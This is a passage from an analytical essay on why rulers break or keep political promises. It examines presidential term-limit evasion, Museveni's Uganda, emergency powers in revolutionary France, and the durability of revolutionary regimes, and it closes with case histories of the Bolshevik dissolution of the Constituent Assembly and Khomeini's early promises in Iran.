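Term limits are easier to accept when they will not take effect for another ten years. According to NDI's *Holding the Line*, 43 of the 45 African countries with executive presidents adopted them. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that compliance is especially hard to secure near the end of a president's last permitted term, because presidents have overwhelming incentives to stay. A president who resists the limit at that point may have sincerely supported it when he had most of a decade in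 office ahead of him.

In *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) examined 234 occasions in 106 countries since 2000 when a president's final permitted term was due to end. They counted formal moves to stay in office, and less formal proposals only if the president took concrete steps towards staying and the proposal caused unrest, such as major protests. They found sixty attempts and estimate that about a third of presidents who reached the end of their final term tried to stay, including about half of those outside the strongest democracies.

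| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Write a new constitution and restart the count of terms | 5 | 5 |
| Have courts reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor whom the president can control | 6 | 2 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| All | 60 | 40 |

None of these presidents simply ignored the constitution. An amendment gives a president a legal basis for staying, but he needs a large majority to pass it, and the campaign gives opponents something to organise against. In Burkina Faso and Paraguay, protesters set fire to the parliament building and the attempts failed. Versteeg and colleagues found that popular resistance explained most failed amendments. Colombia's was the only national court to stop an attempt, while courts helped in 30 percent of the successful ones. The role of popular resistance supports Fearon's argument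 that citizens can enforce a clear public rule together, although two-thirds of attempts succeeded.

In 46 of the sixty attempts, the leader had first come to power through a democratic election. This count may make coup leaders seem more law-abiding than they are, because a ruler who has suspended the constitution has no final term to outstay. By contrast, the Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Term Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2023) reports that ten of fourteen African leaders who had evaded term limits came to power through a coup, civil conflict or military support. The centre infers that leaders who gain power outside the constitution tend to break legal limits later.

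Leaders who seize power by force may go on to evade limits on office, but a list of those who did cannot show how common this is, because it leaves out those who complied. The same publication also lists leaders who left on time. Jerry Rawlings, who had led two coups in Ghana, left office in 2001, and Mohamed Ould Abdel Aziz, who had led one in Mauritania, left in 2019. Mexico's ban on presidential re-election has held since the 1930s.

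Rawlings is also a doubtful example of self-restraint. According to Versteeg and colleagues, he admitted he had wanted to stay in office but knew an attempt would never succeed.

Paul Kagame, whose movement won Rwanda's civil war in 1994, met almost no resistance to extending his time in office. In 2015 more than half the country's voters signed petitions asking parliament to let him run again. Parliament drafted an amendment that would let him stay until 2034, and 98.9 percent approved it in a referendum. He accepted with a show of reluctance, saying, "I don't think that what we need is an eternal leader."

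In *Overstaying Their Welcome*, Grothe and Vaughan (2026) count at least 36 countries whose current heads of state have altered term limits or benefited from changes to them. More than 85 percent of the presidents trying to prolong their time in office govern countries that Freedom House rates Not Free. In October 2025 Chad's rulers abolished presidential term limits and lengthened the term from five years to seven. Mahamat Déby had won an election the year before, which would count as a kept commitment in a simple tally of promised elections.

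### Uganda since 1986

Yoweri Museveni's National Resistance Movement won power in Uganda after a five-year war, capturing the capital in January 1986. During the war it had drawn up a Ten-Point Programme, which began with the restoration of democracy and also promised security, national unity and an end to corruption. Grothe and Vaughan recall that when Museveni took power, he blamed Africa's problems on "leaders who want to overstay in power".

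The new government called itself interim and issued a legal notice limiting its term to four years. In 1989, as the deadline approached, its legislature extended the term by five years. The government was still fighting rebels in the north and east, and a commission had only recently begun consulting the public on a new constitution, so an honest government could reasonably have asked for more time. But the legislature consisted largely of the Movement's members and allies, so the people who decided whether the delay was necessary also benefited from it.

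Uganda's 1995 constitution, completed by a constituent assembly, limited a president to two elected five-year terms and barred anyone over 75 from standing. Museveni won the presidential election of 1996, ten years after taking power. His years as an unelected ruler did not count towards the limit, so the constitution allowed him to stay until 2006. The constitution also continued to restrict political parties, which the Movement blamed for Uganda's earlier violence. His opponents could run as individuals but could not campaign through parties.

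Yoweri Museveni won Uganda's presidency again in 2001 and said that this term would be his last. The constitution required a referendum to change some of its articles, including the length of a presidential term, but not to change the number of terms. Parliament could therefore remove the two-term limit by a two-thirds vote, and it did so in 2005. Members had received five million shillings each beforehand. The government said the money was for consulting constituents, while critics called it a bribe.

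Voters approved the return of party competition in a referendum that same year. Museveni had lifted a restriction on his opponents just as he escaped the term limit that would have removed him. A count of democratic reforms could show progress in 2005, even though the president would now leave office only if he lost an election run by his own state.

The remaining obstacle was the age limit, which would have barred Museveni, who was 73 in 2017, from running in 2021. Parliament abolished it that December, after security officers had dragged opposition members out of the chamber during an earlier debate. The Supreme Court upheld the change in 2019 by four votes to three. Museveni won a seventh term in January 2026, at 81. According to Grothe and Vaughan, security officials used violence against anti-government demonstrators afterwards.

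Museveni has since said that his 1986 remark was about leaders who stay without elections. That reading would make his later conduct consistent with the remark, but it does not apply to the promise of a four-year interim government, the two-term limit or his statement in 2001. Each time, parliament or its predecessor changed the rule before it took effect, so he never had to break the constitution.

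### Did the powers shrink when the danger did?

Defenders of emergency rule reply that real wars forced these measures on governments that would otherwise have kept their commitments. The Bolsheviks made a similar case for the Cheka, their political police, and for banning factions within their party. One way to test this argument is to check whether the powers shrank, perhaps after some delay, once the danger receded.

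The argument that danger drove the repression fits France well in the spring and summer of 1793, when foreign armies were advancing and several large cities were in revolt. Most death sentences during the Terror came from regions of civil war or near the front, which also supports the argument. But the government recaptured Lyon in October and Toulon in December, and it destroyed the main Vendée army just before Christmas, about six months before the law of 22 Prairial. Monthly death sentences peaked in December and January, largely because the authorities were punishing defeated rebels.

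The decline of France's emergency powers in 1794 fits the timing of the change of rulers better than that of any change in the danger. Defenders of the powers can point out that France was still at war in June, and that would-be assassins had targeted two members of the Committee of Public Safety in May. The French victory at Fleurus, which removed the threat of invasion from the north, came only on 26 June. But executions in Paris continued at a high rate for another month, until the deputies removed Robespierre. The powers then shrank quickly, although France was still at war with Austria and Britain.

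In October 1793 the Convention made the return of the constitution conditional on peace. France made peace with Prussia and Spain in 1795, but a general peace came only in 1802. By then Napoleon Bonaparte was in charge, and he used the popularity the peace brought him to become consul for life. Nobody in power treated the peace as a reason to bring back the constitution.

The war argument is more convincing for Uganda's delay in 1989 than for what followed. The Lord's Resistance Army, the most persistent rebel group, fought in the north for nearly two decades, but it was losing ground by 2005 and had largely left the country by the end of 2006. Parliament removed the term limit as the threat declined and the age limit long after the threat had gone. Supporters of these changes relied less on war than on continuity and voters' right to keep a president they liked. If danger had been the main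 reason Museveni stayed, it should have been easier for him to leave as the danger declined.

Some governments do give emergency powers back. Bjørnskov and Voigt's *Returning to the Status Quo Ante?* (2024), which covers 850 emergencies around the world, reports that a fair share of countries very quickly regained their earlier levels of civil liberties and institutional quality. Recovery took longer where the constitution gave the executive more power during an emergency, and in some countries it may never have happened. Countries with permissive rules may differ in other ways, so the rules might not be the cause. Still, the link between recovery and the amount of power granted would be hard to explain if governments responded only to danger.

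## Which promises revolutionary regimes keep

Governments sometimes provoke the wars they use to justify emergency rule. Revolutionaries are especially likely to do this, because many take power intending to seize property, break a church's power or arm rebels in other countries. They often held these aims for years before they won, and some pursued them at great risk to their own rule. Coup leaders usually promise much less, so revolutions are a better test of whether strong beliefs make rulers keep their word.

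### How long revolutionary regimes last

Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020), in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, studied all authoritarian regimes between 1900 and 2015 to see whether those that began in a violent social revolution lasted longer than the rest. *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability* explains how they chose the revolutionary cases. From a list of 355 regimes, they removed those whose rulers had come to power by election, succession or coup, and then those whose rulers never tried to remake society by force. That left eighteen, and the short-lived regimes in Finland and Hungary bring the total to twenty.

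Revolutionary regimes lasted nearly 40 years on average, compared with 15 for other authoritarian regimes, according to The World's *Revolutions and lasting change* (2020). Levitsky and Way report that 71 percent of revolutionary regimes survived at least 30 years, compared with 19 percent of the others.

With so few revolutions, a handful of long-lived regimes could account for much of the difference. Lachapelle and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the longest-lived cases. Even without Mexico, the Soviet Union, China, Vietnam, Cuba and Algeria, revolutionary regimes had a little under half the risk of breaking down. The result was weaker when they also adjusted for whether a party, an army, a monarch or a single leader ruled. With that adjustment, the advantage was no longer clearly distinguishable from chance after they dropped the first four countries. The adjustment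 may be too strict, because revolutions tend to produce strong ruling parties, and adjusting for party rule removes part of the effect of revolution.

These figures measure survival, and a regime that survives for forty years may carry out its programme or abandon it in that time. Levitsky and Way's explanation of why the regimes last links survival to promises.

### From radical measures to secure rule

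Revolutionaries usually inherit a state whose army and police have fallen apart. Most new rulers in a weak position look for allies. In Indonesia after independence, for example, Sukarno tried to bring nationalists, Marxists and religious conservatives into one coalition. Revolutionary rulers tend instead to confiscate land and foreign companies, attack established religion or try to spread their revolution abroad, and so make powerful enemies before they have the means to defend themselves.

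Those enemies fight back, often with foreign help. Civil or foreign wars followed seventeen of the twenty revolutions. Some regimes lost and disappeared, but in those that survived, the fighting strengthened the rulers. Senior figures stopped defecting because they expected to share the regime's fate and their colleagues would treat leaving as treason. The rulers built a new army from their own fighters, so its commanders were usually party leaders too and had little reason to overthrow the party. War also gave the rulers an excuse and the means to destroy rival parties, landowners and other groups that might later have organised an opposition.

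Levitsky and Way also describe two ways in which this sequence can fail.

| Path | Regimes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Radical measures, and the regime survived the reaction | Thirteen, including China, Cuba and Vietnam | Usually decades of secure authoritarian rule |
| Radical measures, and the regime lost a war | Finland (1918), Hungary (1919), Cambodia (1979), Afghanistan (2001) | Early collapse |
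| Radical measures that the rulers soon scaled back | Algeria, Bolivia, Guinea-Bissau | Less danger at first, but repeated coups, splits or revolts later |

The evidence for the army's loyalty is fairly strong. Soldiers overthrew a revolutionary regime only in Bolivia and Guinea-Bissau, and Lachapelle and colleagues estimate that the risk of a coup attempt was about 43 percent lower in revolutionary regimes than in others.

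The evidence that revolutions produce larger armies is weaker. Lachapelle and colleagues compared six revolutionary countries with weighted combinations of similar countries that had no revolution. Cuba's army grew much larger than its comparison and Rwanda's slightly larger, while Nicaragua's was about the same size. The armies of China, Iran and Cambodia were smaller on average. But the comparisons for China and Cambodia matched them poorly even before the revolutions, so those two results mean little.

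### Why elections are harder to keep than land reform

A revolutionary government that wins its war has an army and officials who can carry out its programme. It has also weakened or destroyed many of the groups that could have made it hold an election. Citizens organise the joint resistance that Weingast describes through parties, unions, churches or newspapers, and victorious revolutionaries tend to close these or take them over. The war can therefore make land reform easier while making a constitution harder to enforce.

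In Cuba, Castro carried out the land reform he had promised but did not hold the promised elections. He had committed to both in a 1957 manifesto, which two well-known moderates, Felipe Pazos and Raúl Chibás, signed with him. The 1959 land reform took property from large Cuban and American owners and helped turn the United States against the new government. That November Castro replaced Pazos as head of the central bank with Che Guevara, and by the end of 1960 both Pazos and Chibás had gone into exile. In April 1961 Cuban exiles invaded with American support and lost. Two weeks later Castro told a May Day crowd that the revolution had no time for elections.

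The invasion cannot be the whole explanation, because Castro had been dismissing elections as unnecessary for at least a year before it. But it made him even less likely to keep his promise. The government arrested many thousands of suspected opponents during the invasion. Its army eventually grew from about 5,000 to 300,000, and by then almost nobody inside Cuba could have insisted on a vote.

Huber Matos, one of Castro's leading commanders, resigned in October 1959 over the growing influence of communists and spent twenty years in prison. His removal did little harm to the land reform, but it warned other commanders who might have defended the original promises. Levitsky and Way's statement that Cuba's revolution had no purges is therefore true only if "purges" means mass purges like Stalin's.

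Nicaragua is the main exception among the twenty regimes. The Sandinistas, who overthrew the Somoza dictatorship in July 1979, had promised free elections. They held one in 1984 and won, although some of the opposition boycotted it. They held another in February 1990, lost, and handed over the presidency. Levitsky and Way's argument can partly explain this. The Sandinistas had destroyed fewer of their rivals than Castro had, and the Catholic Church in particular could still mobilise people against them. They also held the 1990 election under pressure, in a country exhausted by war with American-backed rebels, and they expected to win.

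Mexico's revolt of 1910 began under the slogan "effective suffrage, no re-election", and the revolutionaries kept only the second promise. For most of the twentieth century, each president left after a single term, but the ruling party did not lose the presidency until 2000. Ambitious party members had reason to defend the ban on re-election because it gave them a turn in office, whereas effective suffrage would have allowed outsiders to replace the whole party.

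Revolutionary regimes may also break promises to share power. *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (Colgan and Weeks, 2014) found that revolutions frequently end in personalist rule. It argues that revolutions tend to bring aggressive leaders to power, and that leaders are more likely to take their countries into international conflict when they have no strong institutions to restrain them. Revolutions that produced other kinds of government were less likely to lead to such conflict.

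Senior officials in a revolutionary regime can be united because they all obey one man. Castro ruled Cuba without a formal ruling party until 1965, and the party he then founded held no congress until 1975. Such a leader keeps a policy promise only if he still wants to, because his colleagues cannot make him keep it or stop him from taking it to extremes.

### What happened to the land

If unrestrained rulers find promises about policy easier to keep than promises about rules, dictatorships should redistribute land more often than democracies. The political scientist Michael Albertus found that they do in *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), using data from around the world since 1900. He argues that large-scale redistribution requires rulers who do not depend on landowners for support, and that it is easier when no legislature or court can block them.

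A coup, like a social revolution, can produce an unconstrained government that has broken with the landowning class. Egypt's Free Officers broke up large estates after 1952, and the officers who seized power in Peru in 1968 did the same in 1969.

Albertus also argues that rulers may carry out such land reforms to stay in power. Taking land from a rival elite removes wealth it could use against the new rulers, and giving the land to peasants may win their support. Because the reform can serve a ruler's own interests, keeping a promise to carry it out is weaker evidence of his honesty than accepting an election defeat would be.

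Many recipients also got less than they had expected. Albertus's later work shows that dictatorships often gave people land but withheld secure property rights, which left them dependent on the state. Mexico's governments redistributed roughly half the country's land over several decades, but most recipients could not legally sell it or borrow against it.

In China, the Communist government's 1950 land law gave peasants their own plots. About 300 million people had received land by 1953, but by the end of 1956 the government had taken it back and nearly all peasant households belonged to collective farms. The Communists could present collective farming, probably sincerely, as a step towards the socialism they had always advocated. But peasants who had supported them in order to own a farm had lost it, and no party, court or village association could defend the original promise.

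Revolutionary rulers are more likely to keep a policy promise while it increases their power than after it has given other people something the rulers want back. The Chinese government grew stronger by taking estates from landlords, but it was limited in what it could collect while millions of families controlled their own harvests.

Even policies that founders care about deeply may not outlast them. Levitsky and Way find that unity among the leaders weakens as outside threats recede and the founding generation dies, and that ambition and patronage gradually replace belief. Police and surveillance systems last much longer. China's leaders began to dismantle collective farming within a few years of Mao Zedong's death in 1976, but the party kept its monopoly on power. Mexico's ruling party ended land redistribution in 1992 and kept the presidency for eight more years.

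### Belief or survival

These cases can be explained even if revolutionaries care only about power. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, apply selectorate theory to revolutions. They assume that leaders want first to win and keep office, and then to control as much of the state's revenue as possible. In their model, a revolutionary promises a more democratic system that depends on the support of half the population, but the promise need not be true. Once in office, like any ruler, he would rather depend on a smaller group because it is cheaper to satisfy. They note that democratic leaders stay in office only about half as long as autocrats.

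Free speech and assembly make people more productive, which raises such a ruler's tax revenue, but they also make it easier to organise a revolt. Under threat, he can suppress these freedoms or extend them so that fewer people want to rebel. If most of his money comes from oil or foreign aid, he loses less by suppressing them. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that governments with such income tended to become more authoritarian when they faced revolutionary pressure, while those without it tended to become more democratic. These tests concern governments facing a revolt, so they offer only indirect evidence about what revolutionaries do after they win.

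Toro and Pfaff (2025), in *Promises betrayed?*, object that selectorate theory explains the outcome of a revolution only by the scale of the victory and who gets credit for it. They argue that ideology, which they define as a consistent and explicit vision of the future political order, matters too. A vision that challengers declare before the revolutionary crisis affects who joins them and improves their chances of winning. It then limits what they can do with their victory, including which allies they can plausibly accept and how they distribute the gains.

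Suppose a rebel movement has spent ten years telling peasants that landlords are their enemies. After it wins, its leader might find it useful to bring the landlords into his government for their money and foreign contacts. But many of his fighters joined to get rid of them. He may be unable to make the deal even if he no longer believes his own speeches, because his earlier promises attracted the people he now depends on.

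Beliefs can therefore influence a ruler through his supporters as well as his own conscience. This brings Toro and Pfaff's argument closer to selectorate theory than their article's title suggests, because a leader who cares only about survival will still keep a promise if his essential supporters would desert him for breaking it. The two theories differ more clearly when keeping a promise puts the whole regime at risk.

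Levitsky and Way argue that revolutionaries often pursue their founding commitments even when doing so endangers their rule. Cuba's leaders tried to export armed revolution across Latin America in the 1960s against the advice of the Soviet Union, their main protector. In 2001 the Taliban refused to break with al-Qaeda and lost power to an American-led invasion. Rulers who wanted only to stay in office would have had good reason to be more cautious.

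Levitsky and Way also compare revolutionaries who shared a clear ideology before they won with those who did not. Communists in China, Vietnam and Cambodia persisted with radical policies even when the consequences were severe. In Bolivia and Mexico, where the leaders had no shared doctrine, workers or peasants sometimes pressured them into radical measures, but the leaders abandoned these when it suited them.

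This comparison favours ideology as an explanation, but it is not decisive. Leaders who want only power can also misjudge a risk, and Levitsky and Way argue that ideology distorts leaders' understanding of what will succeed. Foreign support also differed. Soviet support made Cuba's radical foreign policy possible, while Bolivia's government depended on the United States, which encouraged moderation. Researchers may also call a movement ideological because it later behaved radically. A stricter test would have them rate each movement's documents from before its victory without knowing what happened afterwards.

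Toro and Pfaff use their historical cases to build and illustrate a theory. Such cases can show that ideology can constrain winners, but not how often it does or whether it usually outweighs the desire to stay in office.

In *When rebels win*, Thaler (2025) also finds that rebels' ideas affect how they govern, using cases that include Nicaragua, Liberia, Uganda and Angola. Thaler distinguishes groups with a political programme from opportunistic ones, and groups that try to include the whole population from those that exclude part of it. Uganda shows that a programme for governing is different from a commitment to leave office. Museveni's movement had a written programme for the state, but he still outstayed each limit on his time in office.

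The two theories mostly agree about elections. A ruler who wants to stay in power will not want to risk losing, and one who believes he is building a just society will not want voters to stop him before he finishes. Ideology would lead a movement to keep a promise about rules only if the rules themselves were central to its beliefs. Levitsky and Way's list cannot show how such a movement would behave, because it includes only governments that set out to remake society by force.

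### Cambodia, 1975–1979

The Khmer Rouge, Cambodia's communist movement, carried out much of its programme almost at once. Its soldiers captured the capital, Phnom Penh, on 17 April 1975 and began forcing out its roughly two million people the same day. Party members who attended a meeting in May later recalled that Pol Pot, the movement's leader, set out plans to abolish money and markets, close the Buddhist monasteries and put the whole population into cooperatives. The new rulers did all of this. Their constitution of January 1976 described a society with neither rich nor poor, in which all important means of production were collective property.

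Between 1.5 and 2 million of Cambodia's roughly eight million people died in less than four years of Khmer Rouge rule. The regime executed many of them, and others died of hunger, overwork and disease. From late 1976, party officials demanded rice harvests of three tonnes per hectare, far more than most of the land could produce, and local leaders often sent the state food that their own cooperatives needed to survive.

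The leaders kept their commitments to specific measures quickly and at great risk to themselves. They also provoked a war with Vietnam, whose army drove them from the capital in January 1979. A researcher who counted only kept promises would have to score their economic programme highly, because they carried out most of the measures they said would bring prosperity, even though the prosperity did not follow.

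During the civil war, the Khmer Rouge fought as part of a front headed by Prince Norodom Sihanouk, the former ruler, whom many peasants revered. The front's 1970 programme promised freedom of speech and religion and protection for private property. After the victory, the Khmer Rouge ignored these promises and confined Sihanouk to his palace. The assembly created by their own constitution met only once. People who had joined the front because of its public programme had helped bring to power a smaller group committed to a different one.

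Devotion to doctrine also cannot explain everything the leaders did, because rulers who believe in their programme can still lie to get rid of rivals. Pol Pot's government killed thousands of its own members for supposed conspiracies. Levitsky and Way report that Ieng Sary, the foreign minister, later admitted that officials had invented such plots to justify the purges.

Whether rulers keep a promise is therefore a separate question from whether keeping it does any good. Many more Cambodians would probably have lived if the Khmer Rouge had given up on abolishing money, markets and private farming after taking power. Vietnam's Communists retreated from their founding commitment to collective farming during the 1980s, returning control of farming to individual households. By 1989 Vietnam, which had struggled to feed itself, was one of the world's largest rice exporters.

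## Case histories of broken promises: Russia and Iran

Russia and Iran are both on Levitsky and Way's list of revolutionary regimes. A count of promises would show little more than that both governments broke theirs. A case history adds the order of events and the choices people had at each step. For example, an invasion may explain why a government closed a parliament just afterward, but it cannot explain a closure that happened six months before the invasion.

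### What the Bolsheviks promised

The Bolsheviks, a radical Marxist party, overthrew Russia's Provisional Government on 7 November 1917. They acted in the name of the soviets, councils that workers, soldiers and peasants had been electing since the fall of the tsar that spring. *First Decrees of Soviet Power* (Akhapkin, 1970) collects their promises. A national congress of soviets promised to propose an immediate peace, hand the landowners' estates to peasant committees, put workers in control of production and let the empire's nations decide their own future. It also promised to "ensure the convocation of the Constituent Assembly at the time appointed". The whole country was to elect this assembly, which would write a constitution, and the Bolsheviks had for months accused the Provisional Government of delaying it.

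The next day the congress set up a government under Vladimir Lenin, the Council of People's Commissars (Sovnarkom). The congress and its Central Executive Committee could replace any commissar. The council was to rule only until the Assembly met, and at first it acted on this promise to leave. Sovnarkom's *Decree on Elections for the Constituent Assembly* (1917) ordered voting to go ahead on 25 November. The day it issued that decree, the council also gave itself power to close newspapers that called for resistance. It described the measure as temporary and promised complete press freedom, within the law, once the new order was secure, but Soviet governments censored the press for some seventy years.

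The Bolsheviks kept several policy promises, at least for a time. They published the tsar's secret treaties. In December 1917 they recognised Finland's independence, and Lenin handed the decree to the Finnish prime minister. But in February 1921 the Red Army invaded Georgia, nine months after Lenin's government had recognised it. The Bolsheviks also took Russia out of the world war with the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk in March 1918. They had called for a peace without annexations, but Russia lost about a third of its population under Germany's terms.

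The promise of land lasted longest. The land decree included a programme compiled from 242 sets of local peasant demands. It abolished private ownership of land and gave its use to anyone who farmed it with their own labour. Each village could choose between household and communal farming. Peasants divided up the estates and farmed them for about twelve years. From late 1929, Joseph Stalin's government forced nearly all of them into collective farms, and at least five million people died in the famine of 1932–33.

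Akhapkin, writing in 1970, still describes the 1917 Decree on Land as giving peasants the land "for use in perpetuity". The decree also let villages decide how to farm. By 1935 they had lost that choice, although the state granted collective farms permanent use of their land that year, so a Soviet loyalist could say it had kept the promise of perpetual use.

### Closing the Constituent Assembly

According to Leon Trotsky, the first commissar for foreign affairs, Lenin wanted to postpone the elections almost as soon as he took power. His colleagues objected that a delay would look terrible after their attacks on the Provisional Government. More than 40 million people voted. The Bolsheviks won just under a quarter of the vote, and the Socialist Revolutionaries, a party supported mainly by peasants, won about 40 percent.

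The Bolsheviks prepared their response before the Assembly opened. In December they outlawed the main liberal party and ordered the arrest of its leaders. On 16 January 1918, two days before the opening, the soviets' Central Executive Committee adopted the *Declaration of the Rights of the Laboring and Exploited People* (1918), which reserved all power to the soviets. The committee also resolved that day to treat any attempt by another body to take over the functions of government as counter-revolutionary, according to the Presidential Library's *Decree on Constituent Assembly dissolution adopted*.

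The Bolsheviks then asked the Assembly to endorse the declaration and so accept that it had no power. The majority refused to discuss it. The Bolsheviks walked out, and late that night so did the Left Socialist Revolutionaries, a breakaway group that had joined their government in December. Lenin (1918), in *Instruction, Night of January 18, 1918*, told the guards to let the remaining deputies leave freely but to admit nobody without special orders. The executive committee dissolved the Assembly the next night, with two votes against and five abstentions.

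In his draft decree, Lenin (1918) gave two main reasons for dissolving the Constituent Assembly. He said the parties had drawn up their candidate lists before the Bolsheviks took power, so voters who supported the Socialist Revolutionaries could not choose between the party's right and left wings. He also argued that the soviets were a higher form of government than any parliament, so giving way to the Assembly would be a step backwards.

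The complaint about the lists had some merit, because the party had split after they were drawn up. But the Bolsheviks had a remedy in the law on recalling deputies that they had proposed in early December. The draft in *In Defence of October* let soviets call new elections to any representative body, "not excluding the Constituent Assembly". If outdated lists had been the government's only objection, it could have used this law. Lenin's other reason would have justified closing the Assembly whoever had won. It was also not new, since the soviets had already existed for months when he promised that his government would last only until the Assembly met.

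Opponents in the executive committee shouted "Dictator" as Lenin rose to defend the decision to dissolve the Constituent Assembly, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Newspapers on the Constituent Assembly* (1918). In an appeal to the peasants, included in Korolev Perevody's *Reactions to the dispersal of the Constituent Assembly, January 1918*, the Socialist Revolutionaries compared the Bolsheviks to the tsars' henchmen. Protest was dangerous by then. Troops had fired on unarmed supporters of the Assembly on the day it opened, killing at least eight, and sailors soon murdered two liberal deputies in their hospital beds. In 1922 the government tried the Socialist Revolutionary leaders and sentenced twelve to death, but suspended the sentences.

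### The Cheka and the Left Socialist Revolutionaries

The government set up the Extraordinary Commission, or Cheka, as its political police on 20 December 1917, when it expected a strike by state employees. The founders meant the Cheka to be temporary, and its job was to carry out preliminary investigations and hand suspects over to revolutionary courts.

In February 1918, as the German army advanced on Petrograd, the government decreed that enemy agents, profiteers and counter-revolutionary agitators be shot on the spot. Isaac Steinberg, a Left Socialist Revolutionary who was commissar of justice, objected and, by his own account, asked Lenin why they bothered with a commissariat of justice at all. The Cheka soon began executing people without trial. It admitted to about 12,700 executions between 1918 and 1920, and most historians believe the true number was far higher.

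In February 1922, with the civil war won, the government abolished the Cheka, which was meant to be temporary. Its successor, the GPU, kept the same head and much of the same staff. The GPU was supposed to send its cases to the courts, but within a year the government had let it exile people and shoot some categories of prisoner without trial.

The Left Socialist Revolutionaries had helped the Bolsheviks close the Assembly, and outlasted it by about six months. They resigned from the government in March 1918 in protest at the treaty with Germany, but kept their seats in the soviets and their posts in the Cheka. They also opposed the armed seizure of grain from peasants. The party hoped to restart the war, and on 6 July two of its members, both working for the Cheka, assassinated the German ambassador on its orders. The Bolsheviks called this an uprising against the soviets. They arrested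 the party's entire delegation to the national congress of soviets, about 350 people, and shot thirteen of its members who had served in the Cheka. Historians still dispute whether the party had meant to overthrow the government. Its leader, Maria Spiridonova, spent most of her remaining years in prison or internal exile, and the security police shot her in 1941.

Unlike the players in Acemoglu and colleagues' model, the Left Socialist Revolutionaries seem not to have asked who would be removed next. Once the Assembly was gone, the Bolsheviks no longer needed a peasant party to support their government's claim to a majority. By the summer of 1918, power-sharing had ended and soviet power had lost most of its practical meaning. Rival socialist parties had won control of a number of city soviets that spring, and the Bolsheviks dissolved several of those soviets.

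### Kronstadt and the ban on factions

By November 1920 the Bolsheviks had driven the last large anti-communist army out of European Russia. The following March the sailors of Kronstadt, a naval fortress near Petrograd that had been a Bolshevik stronghold in 1917, asked the Bolsheviks to keep their original promises. The sailors demanded new elections to the soviets by secret ballot, but did not ask for the Constituent Assembly. They also demanded a free press for workers, peasants and left-wing parties, and the release of socialist prisoners. They wanted peasants to control their own land as long as they hired no labour, a condition that also appears in the 1917 land decree.

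The government blamed the Kronstadt revolt on a former tsarist general and French intelligence. It had some reason for alarm, since peasants were rebelling in several provinces and the ice around the fortress would soon melt, opening it to foreign ships. Its troops took Kronstadt on 18 March. By that summer the authorities had sentenced about 2,100 people to death and sent more than 6,000 to prison or labour camps.

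The Bolshevik party, now called the Communist Party, was holding its congress while the army attacked. The congress replaced grain seizures with a tax, which met one of the peasants' main demands and let the land promise survive for most of the decade. It also banned organised factions within the party. The main target was the Workers' Opposition, whose leaders included Alexander Shlyapnikov, the first commissar of labour. They wanted trade unions to run industry, much as the Bolsheviks had promised in 1917. Lenin argued that a party making such a dangerous retreat could not risk quarrelling in public.

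A secret clause in the ban on factions let the Central Committee, the party's governing body, expel its own members by a two-thirds vote. Karl Radek, a member of the committee, told the congress that the rule might one day be used against people like him, but he supported it anyway. He died in a labour camp in 1939. The crisis of March 1921 passed within months, but the party kept the ban for almost seventy years. Stalin used it against Trotsky and then against each group that opposed him.

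### The delegates of 1934

The Soviet Communist Party held its seventeenth congress in early 1934 and called it the Congress of Victors. In 1956, Nikita Khrushchev told a closed session of a later congress that the police had arrested 1,108 of the 1,966 delegates to the 1934 congress, or 56 percent, for supposed counter-revolutionary crimes. He said Stalin's police had arrested and shot 98 of the 139 full and candidate members of the Central Committee elected there, or 70 percent, mostly in 1937 and 1938. Khrushchev had taken part in the purges himself and wanted to blame Stalin, but historians broadly accept his figures.

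The first Soviet government, the Council of People's Commissars, had fifteen members, according to the list Akhapkin reprints. Four, including Lenin, had died of natural causes by the end of 1933. Stalin's police shot nine others in 1937 and 1938, including Shlyapnikov, and a Soviet agent murdered Trotsky in Mexico in 1940. That left Stalin as the only living member of the government that had made the promises of 1917.

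### What Khomeini said in exile

Ruhollah Khomeini, a senior Shi'ite cleric, led the movement that overthrew the shah of Iran in February 1979. He had spent more than fourteen years in exile, the last few months in a village near Paris, where journalists often asked whether clerics would govern. He had already answered in September 1978, before he left Iraq. In *The various problems of the world and of Iran*, an interview in *Le Figaro*, he said that an Islamic government did not mean that religious leaders would run it.

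Khomeini gave a fuller answer to a reporter from the *Guardian* on 1 November, in *The state of monarchy*. He said, "I do not want to run the government myself," and that he would guide the people in choosing a government and announce its terms to them. He promised that the people would determine the final form of the republic, that parties working for the nation's interests would be free, and that he would dissolve SAVAK, the shah's secret police. He also said women could choose what they wore "within Islamic standards".

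The effect of the qualifications in these answers depended largely on who applied them. Within weeks of the revolution, Khomeini told women in government offices to cover their hair. Thousands marched in protest and officials retreated, but the rule was in force in those offices by the summer of 1980 and later applied to all women in public. A defender could say that he had promised nothing else. The new government dissolved SAVAK, as he had said it would, and built its own security services.

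Khomeini's statements about left-wing groups were sometimes hostile and sometimes vaguely tolerant. Morgana (2021) argues in *'Precarize' and divide* that this vagueness was useful, because openly excluding these groups would have split a movement that still needed to be united. In France, Khomeini never asked for obedience or called himself the movement's leader.

Khomeini understood why promises from a man under pressure are hard to believe. In December 1978, MacNeil, in *Khomeini Interview*, asked him whether he might accept the concessions the shah was offering. Khomeini replied that the shah only wanted to deceive people, and that once he had "fortified his position" he would treat them worse than before. Khomeini's secular allies could have doubted his own promises for the same reason. In that interview he made one unqualified promise, to cut all relations with Israel, and he kept it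 within weeks of taking power.

### Two constitutions

On 4 February 1979 Khomeini appointed Mehdi Bazargan, a religious liberal and engineer, to head a provisional government. He instructed Bazargan to hold a referendum on an Islamic republic and then have an elected constituent assembly approve a constitution. Officials reported that 98 percent voted in favour in the referendum at the end of March, although voters had no description of what an Islamic republic would be.

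The government published a draft constitution in June. It resembled France's, with a strong elected president. A council with a minority of clerics would check that laws were consistent with Islam. The draft gave no office to a ruling jurist, meaning a senior scholar of religious law with authority over the whole state. Khomeini asked for only minor changes and was willing to send it straight to a referendum.

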